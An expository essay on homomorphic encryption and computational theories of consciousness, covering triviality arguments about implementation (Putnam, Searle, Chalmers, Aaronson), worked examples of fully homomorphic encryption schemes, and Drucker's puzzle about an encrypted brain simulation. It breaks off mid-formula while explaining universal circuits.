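# Would an encrypted mind be conscious? Homomorphic encryption and computational theories of consciousness

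## When does a physical system carry out a computation? The debate from 1988 to 2011

Computational functionalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for a conscious mind, whatever the hardware is made of. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer carry out any computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, raises a puzzle for that view. Around 2011, the theoretical computer scientist Andy Drucker asked whether a human brain simulated in this way would be conscious if the only key that could decrypt the data were in another galaxy. Scott Aaronson, also a theoretical computer scientist, made the question widely known in 2014.

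The puzzle depends on an older problem. If running a computation is enough for a mind, there has to be a fact about which objects are running which computations. Most people would say that a laptop computes and a rock does not, but it is hard to say why.

### Why running a program might be enough for a mind

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that a mental state such as pain is a certain state of the brain. An octopus has most of its neurons in its arms and nothing like a human cortex, yet it avoids harm and learns to stay away from places where it was injured. If octopuses feel pain, pain can't be a state that only human brains have. Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" for the idea that physically different systems can have the same mental state. Putnam concluded that a state is pain because of the role it plays among inputs, behavior and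 other mental states, and he described that role as a state of an abstract computing machine.

The octopus is weak evidence about experience, though. The forum essay *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* points out that octopus pain and human pain clearly play similar roles but may not feel alike. Anyone who infers from the similar roles that they do feel alike has already assumed functionalism.

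In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), which he wrote in 1993 and published in part in 1994, the philosopher David Chalmers gave an argument that does not depend on other species. It starts from a system's causal organization, the pattern of which parts affect which others. Most properties are lost if everything except this pattern changes. For example, a stomach whose parts were replaced with metal ones that interact in the same pattern would not digest food. Chalmers argued that mental properties, by contrast, are preserved whenever the pattern is. Since a computation is just a specification of such a pattern, a computer that really had the pattern of a brain would also have the brain's mental properties, apart from those that depend on the brain's surroundings.

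Chalmers's main support for this is a thought experiment about replacing neurons, which he worked out in detail in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). A silicon chip replaces one neuron in a person's brain and responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron would have. Chips then replace the other neurons one by one until the brain is all silicon. The person's behavior never changes. If the silicon brain has no experience, then consciousness either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded along the way. If it faded, then at some stage the person would see a washed-out pink but sincerely report a vivid red, with nothing wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers found both outcomes hard to believe and concluded that the silicon brain has the same experiences as the original. He presented this as a plausibility argument, not a proof.

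The argument has a known weak point, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls the "audience problem". People who doubt that silicon can be conscious have no reason to trust what a half-silicon person reports. It is also unclear whether anyone could build the chips, because real neurons exchange chemicals as well as electrical signals, and perhaps only a neuron can do everything a neuron does. That would not refute Chalmers, because, as Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the principle that experience follows organization is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons, glia and the like can have that organization. Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only systems that copy the brain part by part, so it doesn't support the idea that any program with the right outputs has a mind.

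### Matching physical states to abstract ones

A physical system implements an abstract computation when it carries that computation out. For example, a metronome implements a simple machine with two states, A and B, and a rule that each state leads to the other. If every position of the arm left of center counts as A and every position right of center counts as B, the arm alternates between A and B, as the rule requires.

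In general, a physical system implements a machine if there is a mapping f from physical states to the machine's states that preserves the machine's transitions. This means that whenever the system is in a physical state p and the machine's rule takes f(p) to S, the system must next enter a physical state q with f(q) = S. The mapping can assign many physical states to the same machine state, as it does with the positions of the arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this the simple mapping account and traces it to Putnam's papers of the 1960s. The account doesn't limit which physical states can be grouped together, and Putnam later used that freedom to argue against functionalism.

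### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton (an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which). Chalmers (1996) quotes the central steps in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

Putnam assumed that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because it is always receiving radiation and gravitational influence from changing things around it. We can divide a rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals. The group s₁ contains all the exact physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ those of the second, and so on up to s₇. Since the rock is never in the same state twice, these groups do not overlap. We can then label each group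 with a state of the machine we want the rock to implement. The table does this for Putnam's own example, the two-state machine, and for a machine that cycles through three states.

| Time | Rock's state | Label, two-state machine (A → B → A) | Label, three-state machine (C → D → E → C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | s₁ | A | C |
| 12:01–12:02 | s₂ | B | D |
| 12:02–12:03 | s₃ | A | E |
| 12:03–12:04 | s₄ | B | C |
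| 12:04–12:05 | s₅ | A | D |
| 12:05–12:06 | s₆ | B | E |
| 12:06–12:07 | s₇ | A | C |

Being in state A then means being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇. Under that definition, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the machine would. With finer time slices and a longer list of labels, the same method works for a machine with any number of states.

If this is right, and if running the right automaton is enough for a mind, then rocks have minds. Putnam concluded instead that computational functionalism can't be the foundation for a theory of the mind. This is called a triviality argument, because it says that implementing a computation is trivial if any mapping is allowed. A rock doesn't have the inputs and outputs of a computer, so for automata that have them, Putnam argued for a weaker result. He claimed that any system with the right input-output behavior implements every automaton with that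 behavior, whatever goes on inside. Functionalism would then collapse into behaviorism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

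Searle cared more about a further claim, that computation depends on an observer. A carburetor can be brass or steel, but its physical effect makes it a carburetor, whereas something is a computer, he argued, only because somebody treats its physical states as 0s and 1s. If so, computation could not explain how a brain produces a mind, since the brain was producing one before anybody described it. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation could probably rule out the result that a wall runs WordStar, but he thought it would not solve this deeper problem.

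### Chalmers's conditions on the mapping

Chalmers accepted Putnam's assumption about rocks and attacked the notion of implementation. A metronome arm on the left will swing to the right however it got there, but a rock's next state is not guaranteed in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun, with its rising temperatures labeled 0, 1, 0, 1. In the evening, the same rock at the same starting temperature may not warm up, and then it would not go through that sequence.

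Chalmers therefore requires the mapping to support counterfactuals, which are claims about what the system would have done if its state or input had been different. Putnam's rock fails this test in two ways. A slightly different environment could have put the rock in a state that Putnam's mapping does not label. And if the machine has states that it did not enter between 12:00 and 12:07, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Putnam had matched the rock only to a trace, the list of states that the machine visits on one run. Chalmers remarked that a videotape of someone's life also goes through the right sequence but does not think. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, still require the correspondence to hold across inputs and perturbations, but they also require "intrinsic realization", meaning that the states must be the system's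 own.

Chalmers showed that this condition is too easy to meet on its own, which is a problem for functionalists. His argument applies to any object that contains a clock (a part that reliably runs through a sequence of states) and a dial (a part that stays where it is set). Marks on a rock can serve as the dial. The notation [i, j] means clock reading i with dial setting j.

1. The dial is actually at 1. Label [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on with the states that the machine goes through on the actual run.
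2. Pick a machine state that the run missed. Label [1, 2] with it, and label [2, 2], [3, 2] and so on with the states that would follow.
3. Use further dial settings until no machine states are left over.

Every counterfactual is now true. If the dial had been at 2, the object would have gone through the other sequence. So anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. Inputs make the construction harder but don't prevent it. For example, a device that always outputs zero, if it has a dial and records its inputs, implements a machine that tests each input for primality and then outputs zero whatever the result.

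Chalmers attributed the problem to the kind of automaton being used, whose states are bare labels with no inner structure. Nobody would describe a brain that way. He replaced these with combinatorial-state automata, in which a state is a list of components, like the cells of a computer's memory, and the next value of each component depends on the current values of the others. To implement one, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, and the transitions must be correct for every combination of values. With 1,000 components of ten possible values each, there are at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ transitions, and each must lead to the correct one of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible results. Searle's wall almost certainly does not meet this requirement. On this account, a single object can still implement several computations at once, and people can choose which of them to talk about, but that choice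 does not affect which ones the object implements.

That seems a good answer to the claim that walls run every program, but it is less clearly an answer to Searle's deeper claim that every assignment of computational states comes from outside. Chalmers needs only that a suitable assignment exists, and someone who agrees with Searle will want to know why its existence alone should produce an experience.

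The appeal to counterfactuals is also open to objection. Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that blocking a part of a machine that is idle at the time should not change what the machine experiences, even though it changes what the machine would have done. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) made the related argument that, over a limited period, any open physical system still implements the trace of a program's run. If experience depends only on what actually happens, functionalists cannot use counterfactuals to exclude Putnam's rock, and they have no other obvious way to do so. Chalmers's short answer was that counterfactuals are part of what it means to have a computational organization, though he granted that Maudlin's argument needed a fuller treatment.

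Chalmers left a gap in the component condition as well. If every region of a system stores a copy of everything that has happened in all the other regions, a contrived mapping can again make the system implement anything. He noted that such a system with three components would triple in size at each step, growing by a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ in 100 steps, so no physical system could keep this up for long. Jacques Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* gives an example small enough to fit on a table. Eight weights, each twice as heavy as the one before, have their own spots on a scale. The pointer shows the total, which identifies exactly which weights are on the scale. If each pointer position is labelled "prime" or "not prime", the scale counts as testing numbers up to 255 for primality. Its inputs are in separate places, and it would have given the right answer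 for any other loading. But the scale only adds up weights, and whoever wrote the labels had to work out which numbers were prime.

### Aaronson's waterfall

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, turned that complaint into a general restriction. He discussed a version of the triviality argument about a waterfall. In this version, someone picks n possible starting states of the waterfall, each of which leads to a different final state, and any reshuffling σ of the numbers 1 to n. They label the starting states 1 to n, and label the final state reached from state i with σ(i). Under these labels, the waterfall computes σ, which could represent a program for playing chess.

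Aaronson argued that getting a chess move out of a waterfall would take two procedures, one to turn a chess position into a starting state of the waterfall and another to turn the final state into a good move. Both would have to be efficient, meaning that the number of steps grows only as a power of the problem's size. Computer scientists call such a translation a reduction. He thought it overwhelmingly likely that any reduction from chess to waterfalls would work out the chess move without the waterfall's help. He conjectured that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't use one and needs similar time and memory. If he is right, the waterfall contributes nothing to the computation, and this conclusion doesn't depend on anybody's point of view.

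Aaronson assumed a "reasonable" way of writing down the waterfall's states, and a skeptic might object that this assumption already contains the conclusion. He answered that every computational problem comes with a commitment about how to write down its inputs and outputs. For example, factoring whole numbers is trivial if they are given as products of primes, but nobody would call that solving the factoring problem.

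Aaronson also noted that his own field had faced the same difficulty. Theorists identify the hardest problems among those with efficient solutions by showing that all the others reduce to them. If a reduction may use any efficient procedure, this test is useless, because the procedure can ignore the supposedly hard problem and solve the other one directly. Theorists therefore usually restrict reductions to a weaker kind of computation, such as one with very little working memory. He suggested the same rule for philosophers. Under it, a claim that a waterfall's computation is equivalent to playing chess has content only if someone can do the translation with resources too weak to play chess or simulate the waterfall.

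Aaronson's test deals with Mallah's scale, where the arithmetic happens in assigning the labels, and with Putnam's rock, where somebody has to run the automaton to know which label comes next. But the chess conjecture is unproven, and proving it would require detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls. Efficiency also describes how a method's running time grows with the size of the problem, while a rock or a brain is one object of a fixed size. Aaronson acknowledged the general difficulty elsewhere in the paper, noting that perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take around 10⁶⁰ steps, yet technically counts as efficient because that number is fixed. He replied that such absurd constants are rare enough in practice for the theory to be a good guide. The more important limit here is that his test concerns whether the waterfall would help someone play chess, and whether a mind exists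 in a system may not depend on the system's usefulness to anyone outside it.

### A mapping that nobody can find

Chalmers's definition requires that a mapping exist, but not that anyone be able to work it out. Aaronson's restriction concerns how much work the translation takes. The difference hardly matters for the rock and the waterfall, whose mappings fail both requirements, but another mapping could meet one and fail the other. Multiplying 43 by 37 to get 1,591 is easier than starting from 1,591 and recovering 43 and 37. Similarly, a mapping could be definite but too hard to work out for anyone who had only the machine to study.

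A machine's states could follow the transitions of some computation under one fixed mapping, and would have done so from other starting states and with other inputs, even though finding the mapping would take longer than the universe has existed. The machine does the computing, so the complaint about the waterfall does not apply. It passes Chalmers's counterfactual test, but for anyone trying to translate its states, it fails Aaronson's demand for efficiency. This leaves open whether the machine is carrying out the computation.

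## How a computer works on data it cannot read: homomorphic encryption since 2009

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer work on data it cannot read. Encryption turns readable data, called plaintext, into scrambled data, called ciphertext. Decryption reverses this using a secret number called the decryption key. With ordinary encryption, a computer without the key can store or forward the ciphertext but can't do useful work on the data inside. With FHE, it can run any program on the ciphertext. The output is also a ciphertext, and decrypting it gives the answer the program would have given on the plaintext.

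Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos suggested computing on encrypted data in 1978. The RSA cryptosystem, which Rivest and Adleman had recently helped to invent, already allowed multiplication. In its basic form, RSA encrypts a number x as xᵉ modulo N (the remainder when xᵉ is divided by N), where e and N are public. Since xᵉ · yᵉ = (xy)ᵉ, multiplying the encryptions of x and y gives an encryption of xy. RSA has no similar method for addition. Later schemes allowed addition but not multiplication, and one from 2005 allowed any number of additions but only one multiplication. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices*, Gentry (2009) described the first plausible scheme with no such limit.

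### Turning a program into additions and multiplications

Computers store data as bits, each of which is 0 or 1, and programs run as simple operations on bits, called gates. Every gate can be built from addition and multiplication modulo 2, which means keeping only whether a result is even (0) or odd (1). Addition gives XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Multiplication gives AND, which outputs 1 only when both are. For example, NOT x is 1 + x, and x OR y is x + y + xy.

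A network of gates is called a circuit. For example, the circuit xy + yz + xz switches on when at least two of its three inputs are on, a bit like a crude neuron. Gentry notes in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* that a program that takes T steps becomes a circuit with at most about T log T gates, so the conversion does not make it much longer. A scheme that can add and multiply encrypted bits as often as necessary can therefore run any program on them.

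### A scheme that uses only whole numbers

Gentry's first scheme needs some advanced algebra, but van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, found a version that needs only arithmetic. The key is a secret odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, choose two random whole numbers r and q, with r much smaller than p, and compute

c = m + 2r + pq.

Dividing c by p to decrypt it leaves a remainder of m + 2r. Since 2r is even, the remainder is odd if m is 1 and even if m is 0.

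Suppose p is 101. With r = 2 and q = 7, the ciphertext for 1 is 1 + 4 + 707 = 712. With r = 1 and q = 5, another ciphertext for 1 is 1 + 2 + 505 = 508. The table shows what happens when someone who does not know p adds and multiplies these numbers.

| Calculation | Result | Remainder modulo 101 | Decrypts to | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 712 + 508 | 1,220 | 8 | 0 | 1 XOR 1 = 0 |
| 712 × 508 | 361,696 | 15 | 1 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
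| 712 × 508 × 712 | 257,527,552 | 75, which counts as −26 | 0 | 1 AND 1 AND 1 = 1 |

The addition works because 712 is 5 more than a multiple of 101 and 508 is 3 more, so their sum is 8 more than a multiple. Likewise, their product is 5 × 3 = 15 more than a multiple. Longer calculations work the same way. With r = 1 and q = 3, 305 is a ciphertext for 0. The crude neuron's calculation for inputs 1, 1 and 0 then becomes 712 × 508 + 508 × 305 + 712 × 305 = 733,796. Dividing this by 101 leaves a remainder of 31, which is odd, so the neuron is on.

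Decryption is therefore a mapping in the sense of the simple mapping account. It assigns a bit to each number in the machine's memory, and adding two numbers and decrypting the sum gives the same result as decrypting each number and taking the XOR of the two bits. This holds for all the inputs the machine could have received, as Chalmers's counterfactual condition requires, provided the calculation avoids the kind of failure in the last row.

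Cryptographers also require compactness, which means that decrypting a result takes the same amount of work however long the program was. Gentry points out that without this requirement, a trivial scheme would qualify, in which the machine sends back the original ciphertexts with a description of the program, and the owner of the key decrypts them and runs the program. That would be like Aaronson's waterfall, where whoever translates the final state does all the computing. In a compact scheme, the machine must have run the program, because decrypting takes too little work to include running it. The products in the table get longer with each multiplication, but van Dijk and colleagues keep them short by publishing very large numbers close to multiples of p, which the machine uses to reduce its results.

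### Noise

The last row of the table is wrong because of noise, which is the distance between a ciphertext and the nearest multiple of p. In the full scheme, noise can be negative as well as positive, so decryption counts from whichever multiple is closer. The number 257,527,552 is 75 above one multiple of 101 and 26 below the next. Decryption therefore gives −26, which is even, so the answer comes out as 0. Once the noise exceeds half of p, decryption can give the wrong answer.

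Without noise, however, the scheme would be easy to break. If r were always 0, every ciphertext for 0 would be an exact multiple of the key, like 707 and 505. Euclid's method for finding greatest common divisors is fast even for enormous numbers, and for these two it gives the key, 101. The numbers 712 and 508 are only close to multiples of 101, and their greatest common divisor is 4, which doesn't help an attacker. Finding the key p from numbers close to its multiples is called the approximate GCD problem. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that anyone who could efficiently break their basic scheme could also efficiently solve this problem, and for suitable sizes of number they knew of no efficient method.

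Those sizes depend on a security parameter λ, which the user raises to make attacks harder. In Gentry's example setting, the noise starts with λ bits, p has λ² bits and q has λ⁵ bits. If λ is 128, p is 16,384 bits long and a single encrypted bit takes up about four gigabytes. Multiplying two equally noisy ciphertexts doubles the length of the noise, so after seven rounds of multiplication the noise is as long as the key. The formulas describe how the sizes grow and are not recommended settings, and later schemes are far more efficient. *A Survey on Transciphering and Symmetric Ciphers for Homomorphic Encryption* still lists slow encryption and large ciphertexts as obstacles to practical use.

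### Bootstrapping

Seven rounds of multiplication are far too few to simulate anything complicated. Decrypting a noisy ciphertext and encrypting its bit again would reset the noise, but the machine doesn't have the key. Gentry's main idea in 2009 was to let the machine do the decryption while the key and the resulting bit stay encrypted. Decryption is a program that takes a key and a ciphertext and outputs a bit, so a machine that can run programs on encrypted data can run this one too, if someone gives it an encrypted copy of the key.

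1. The owner encrypts each bit of the secret key and gives the results to the machine.
2. When a ciphertext c becomes noisy, the machine writes out the circuit for decrypting c. The number c is built into the circuit, and the key is its input.
3. The machine runs this circuit on the encrypted key.
4. The output is an encryption of whatever decrypting c would have given, which is the hidden bit m.

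Decrypting removes the old noise, so the new ciphertext has only the noise that builds up in step 3. Halevi (2017) emphasizes in *Homomorphic Encryption* that the machine computes only on the fresh encryption of the key, and c only determines which circuit it runs. The bit m never appears in readable form. Gentry called this procedure bootstrapping. It works if the scheme can run its own decryption circuit, plus one more gate, before the noise becomes too large. The machine can then refresh its ciphertexts at every gate and continue computing indefinitely.

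Gentry explains this with the example of a jeweler who distrusts her workers. She locks her gold in a box with built-in gloves, so that the workers can handle it but can't take it out. The gloves stiffen after a minute, which is too soon to finish a complicated piece. So she also provides a second box with the key to the first locked inside. When the gloves stiffen, a worker puts the first box into the second through a one-way slot, unlocks it using the second box's gloves, and keeps working.

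The whole-number scheme narrowly misses the requirement, because decrypting c involves dividing it by p, and long division adds too much noise. To fix this, the owner publishes a long list of numbers, a few of which add up to almost exactly 1/p, give or take an even number. Before decryption, the machine multiplies c by every number on the list. Decryption then only has to add up the few products that matter, and the key now identifies those products. This is safe only if finding the right few numbers is hard, which is an extra assumption.

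### What the machine is given

The owner of an FHE key usually publishes a public key and an evaluation key. The public key lets anyone encrypt new values. In the whole-number scheme, it is essentially a list of ciphertexts for 0, such as 305, 408 and 913. To encrypt 1, a person picks some of these at random and adds 1 to their sum. For example, 1 + 305 + 408 = 714, which leaves 7 modulo 101 and so decrypts to 1. The evaluation key is the data a machine needs to compute on ciphertexts, and in schemes with bootstrapping it includes the encrypted secret key. A machine can therefore have an encrypted copy of the secret key in its memory even when every readable copy is very far away.

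One safe way to hand out a decryption key is to use a chain of keys, with the first encrypted under the second, the second under the third, and so on. Halevi proves that this is secure if the underlying encryption is. But the owner has to decide the chain's length in advance, and each layer of the circuit has a different decryption key. The other method, which gives FHE in the full sense, is to encrypt a single key under itself. That key then decrypts every stage of a run of any length. This method requires the assumption, called circular security, that publishing a key encrypted under itself doesn't help an attacker. Gentry knew of no attack on his scheme that exploited such a ciphertext, and thought that schemes made insecure by publishing one tend to be contrived, but circular security is hard to prove.

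### Learning with errors

Gentry's original scheme used lattices, which are regular grids of points in many-dimensional space. The multiples of 101, evenly spaced along a line, form a one-dimensional lattice. In his scheme, as in the whole-number version, a ciphertext is a lattice point plus a small error that contains the message. From 2011, Zvika Brakerski, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and others built schemes in which the error grows much more slowly. Many of these schemes rely on a problem called learning with errors, which Oded Regev had introduced some years earlier.

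The problem is to solve a set of equations that are all slightly wrong. Here are three equations modulo 17 in which the right-hand side may be off by 1:

- 2s₁ + 5s₂ ≈ 8
- 4s₁ + s₂ ≈ 1
- 6s₁ + 11s₂ ≈ 10

I made them from the secret s₁ = 3, s₂ = 7, for which the exact values are 7, 2 and 10.

If the equations had no errors, the elimination method taught in school would find the secret quickly, even with hundreds of unknowns. But each step of elimination combines the errors of several equations, and they soon become too large for the method to recover the secret. In general, the secret is a list s of n numbers modulo q. The public data are a random table of coefficients A and the results b = sA + η, where η is a list of small random errors. The task is to find s from A and b.

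Regev also showed how to encrypt with such equations. The public key is a long list of them. To encrypt a 0, the sender adds up a random selection from the list, which gives a new equation that is still approximately true. To encrypt a 1, the sender does the same and then adds about q/2 to the right-hand side. Someone who knows s can decrypt the result by putting s into the equation and checking whether the two sides nearly agree, which means 0, or differ by about q/2, which means 1.

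Multiplication is more complicated. In a 2013 scheme by Gentry, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters, which Halevi explains in detail, a ciphertext for the bit b is a matrix C, a square table of numbers. In a simplified version, multiplying the key s by C gives b times s. For two ciphertexts, s × C₁ × C₂ = b₁s × C₂ = b₁b₂s, so the product of the matrices encrypts the product of the bits. This version is insecure because anyone who has C can use standard algebra to find s. The real scheme makes the relation only approximate and adds a step to keep the errors from growing too fast.

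Nobody has proved that learning with errors is hard, but there is good evidence that it is. Regev showed that an efficient method for solving random cases would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice, even the hardest. Later work connected learning with errors to other lattice problems without using quantum algorithms.

### What the encryption guarantees

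The standard definition of security, called semantic security, describes a guessing game. An observer knows the public key and receives a ciphertext c of either 0 or 1. The observer's advantage is

| Pr[observer answers 1 when c encrypts 1] − Pr[observer answers 1 when c encrypts 0] |.

An observer who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. The scheme is secure if every efficient observer has a negligible advantage, meaning one that, for every number k, is smaller than 1/λᵏ once λ is large enough. This security then extends to longer messages, so an efficient observer can't tell which of two messages of equal length a ciphertext contains, even after choosing both messages.

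The definition doesn't mention computing on ciphertexts, and Halevi explains that it doesn't have to, because that procedure is public and uses no secrets. Suppose someone records every state of a machine during an encrypted run. An efficient observer could have computed the whole recording from the initial ciphertexts, the program and the published keys. If the scheme is secure even when the evaluation key is public, watching the machine reveals nothing more about the data.

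The guarantee covers only the contents of the data. Observers can still see how much data there is and how long the computation takes. They can also see the program, unless the owner encrypts it too and has the machine run a general-purpose circuit that takes the encrypted program as input.

### Hard to compute, but not absent

Some kinds of encryption hide data from everyone without the key, however much time they have. In a one-time pad, the key is a random string of bits as long as the message, and the ciphertext is the XOR of the two. The ciphertext 0110 decrypts to 1011 with the key 1101 and to 0000 with the key 0110. Each of the 16 possible four-bit messages corresponds to exactly one of the 16 possible keys, so nobody without the key can learn anything from the ciphertext about which message was encrypted. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security.

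FHE normally gives only computational security, because its public data still determine the key. The small public key above (305, 408 and 913) is an example. Suppose everyone knows that the secret key is an odd number from 65 to 127, and that each number in the public key differs from a multiple of it by 0, 2 or 4. Of the 32 candidates, only 101 and 103 fit 305. Both also fit 408, but only 101 fits 913. The three public numbers therefore determine the secret key, and with it the contents of every ciphertext.

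The same is true of learning with errors. Modulo 17, there are 289 possible pairs of secret numbers. A wrong pair has a 3 in 17 chance of fitting a random equation whose error is at most 1, so the chance that at least one wrong pair fits ten such equations is below 1 in 100,000. Halevi argues more generally that the public data almost always allow only one secret, although computing it seems to be hard. Somebody with unlimited time could try every possible key. Public information therefore normally determines what an FHE ciphertext contains, though cryptographers can also build special ciphertexts with two equally good readings.

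The security proof for Regev's encryption replaces the public key with completely random numbers that have no corresponding secret key. If learning with errors is hard in the required sense, no efficient observer can notice the change. But a ciphertext made with the random numbers contains almost no information about the encrypted bit. So under this assumption, efficient observers can't distinguish a ciphertext with definite contents from one with practically none, even though only the first has a key that decrypts it.

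### Why encryption has to be random

A scheme that always turned the same bit into the same ciphertext could not be semantically secure, because an observer could encrypt 0 with the public key and check whether the result matched the ciphertext. Random choices such as r and q prevent this by giving each bit an enormous number of possible ciphertexts. This randomness also lets a server look up an encrypted file without learning which one it was. The server holds all the encrypted files and computes the encrypted answer, but that answer looks unrelated to the stored copy of the same file.

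The lack of randomness is even more damaging for homomorphic schemes. In 2002, seven years before Gentry's scheme, van Dam, Hallgren and Ip showed in *Quantum Algorithms for some Hidden Shift Problems* how a quantum computer could break any scheme that allows addition and multiplication modulo a prime n, if there is an efficient test for whether a ciphertext encrypts 0. The attacker has a ciphertext for an unknown number s and proceeds as follows.

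1. If s is not 0, raise its ciphertext to the power n − 1. This gives a ciphertext for 1, because sⁿ⁻¹ always leaves 1 modulo n. Adding this to itself gives a ciphertext for any number x.
2. Compute a ciphertext for x + s and raise it to the power (n − 1)/2. The hidden result is 1 if x + s is a nonzero square modulo n, −1 if it is not a square, and 0 if x + s is 0.
3. Add 1, 0 or −1 and use the test for 0 to find out which of the three it was.

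Modulo 7, the squares are 1, 2 and 4, so the numbers from 0 to 6 give the pattern 0, +, +, −, +, −, −. If s is 3, the attacker sees −, +, −, −, 0, +, +, which is the same pattern starting three places further along. When n is huge, trying shifts one at a time would take far too long. A quantum computer can process all values of x in superposition and find the shift efficiently.

Aaronson explained in *My long, complexity-theoretic journey* that the attack behind this result applies to deterministic schemes, whereas Gentry's is probabilistic. When Gentry's scheme appeared, the result had seemed to imply that a quantum computer could break it. In a reply to a reader, Aaronson added that the main issue is whether an attacker can recognize encryptions of zero. The scheme's random choices can come from a good pseudorandom generator instead of true randomness. If that change made encryptions of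 zero recognizable, someone could efficiently tell the generator's output from true randomness, which a good generator rules out.

### No branching on hidden data

Ordinary programs constantly use their data to choose what to do next. A machine that can't read the data can't do this, and if it could, its choices would reveal something about the data to anyone watching. Malik and Kulkarni, in *COIL*, describe the standard solution, which is to execute every possible path. If b is the hidden bit that decides between the results x and y, the machine computes both and combines them as bx + (1 + b)y modulo 2, which equals x when b is 1 and y when b is 0.

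Loops cause a similar problem, since the machine can't detect when to stop. The simplest solution is to fix the number of rounds in advance and make any extra rounds change nothing. *Towards an Interpreter for Efficient Encrypted Computation*, by Fletcher, van Dijk and Devadas, explores more efficient ways to schedule such programs. Searching also becomes slower. An ordinary computer can find an entry in a sorted list of a million by checking about 20, but an encrypted search has to process all million. Gentry explains that skipping half of the entries would reveal that they didn't matter.

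An encrypted simulation of a brain, in which every intermediate state is a ciphertext, would have to work this way. If a simulated neuron did one thing when it fired and another when it stayed silent, the machine would compute both outcomes every time and cancel one by multiplying it by an encrypted 0. The machine would perform the same sequence of additions and multiplications whether the simulated person was asleep or in pain, and only the ciphertexts would differ.

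## An encrypted brain with its key in another galaxy: the puzzle and the first answers, 2011 to 2017

In August 2011, two years after Gentry's first scheme, Aaronson asked in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* what homomorphic encryption implies for debates about the meaning of computations. He left the question to others.

Andy Drucker's thought experiment dates from about 2011, when he was Aaronson's student. In *Cerebrum-stuffer from Shtetl Claus* (2011), Aaronson thanked him for his work as teaching assistant on a course in philosophy and theoretical computer science that ended that December. Aaronson looked back on the puzzle in *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* (2022). He asked whether the encrypted brain simulation would produce any consciousness in this galaxy, where nobody has the key or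 can efficiently distinguish the program's state at any moment from a random string of bits.

### Drucker's puzzle beside two others

The puzzle reached a wider audience through a talk that Aaronson gave in 2014 at a workshop on quantum physics at an IBM research center. The written version, *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, is aimed at people who already accept that a mind is a computational process. Aaronson had firmly believed this for seven or eight years and still had some sympathy for it. But it bothered him that nobody had said exactly what a process must do to be conscious, and he listed several unclear cases.

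Aaronson considered a giant lookup table that contains a person's response to every possible sequence of stimuli. To reply to a question, a machine would find the entry for the whole conversation so far and read out the response. The table would behave just like the person, but it would be far too big for the observable universe. Even a conversation of 1,000 characters, with 27 symbols to choose from, has about 10¹⁴³¹ possible versions. Aaronson asked whether such a table would be conscious, and if so, whether anybody would have to consult it.

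In another case, a computer simulates a brain three times and takes a majority vote, only to guard against errors. It is unclear whether this creates three minds or one, and whether it matters if the runs happen on different planets or in different centuries. An ordinary brain also has a lot of redundancy, so perhaps each of us already exists in several copies.

Drucker's case is almost the reverse of the lookup table. The table behaves like a person without working anything out, whereas the encrypted simulation works everything out, neuron by neuron, but behaves in a way that makes no sense to anyone nearby. Connected to a loudspeaker, it would produce noise. People who deny that the table has a mind because of how it gets its answers can't use that reason against the encrypted brain, and people who judge minds by conversation, as in the Turing test, have no intelligible conversation to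 judge.

### Hidden data and hidden programs

In this scenario, "the only key" must mean the only readable copy, because bootstrapping requires the machine to hold an encrypted copy of the key. The owner must also have destroyed the original brain scan and the random numbers used to encrypt it. With either of them, someone here could read the starting state and rerun the whole simulation in readable form.

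The evaluation key, however, has to stay. A commenter in a 2014 forum thread about the talk, *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, pointed out that with known schemes a machine can perform only a few operations without the published key material. So the run would soon end without the evaluation key, though it doesn't need the decryption key. Since the public data normally determine the decryption key, the contents of the ciphertexts are just as definite when that key is in another galaxy, but people here would have to compute it instead of looking it up.

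FHE hides the data but not the program. An onlooker who reads the program may therefore know that a brain simulator is running without knowing whose brain it is or what it is thinking.

To hide the program as well, its owner can encrypt it and give it to a universal circuit, which runs any program up to a certain size. A single gate is enough to show the idea. A gate with inputs x and y has four possible outputs: t₀₀ when both inputs are 0, t₀₁ when x is 0 and y is 1, and likewise t₁₀ and t₁₁. This formula, modulo 2, selects the right one:

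t₀₀(1 + x)(1 + y) + t₀₁(1 + x)y + t₁₀x(1 + y) + t₁₁xy.

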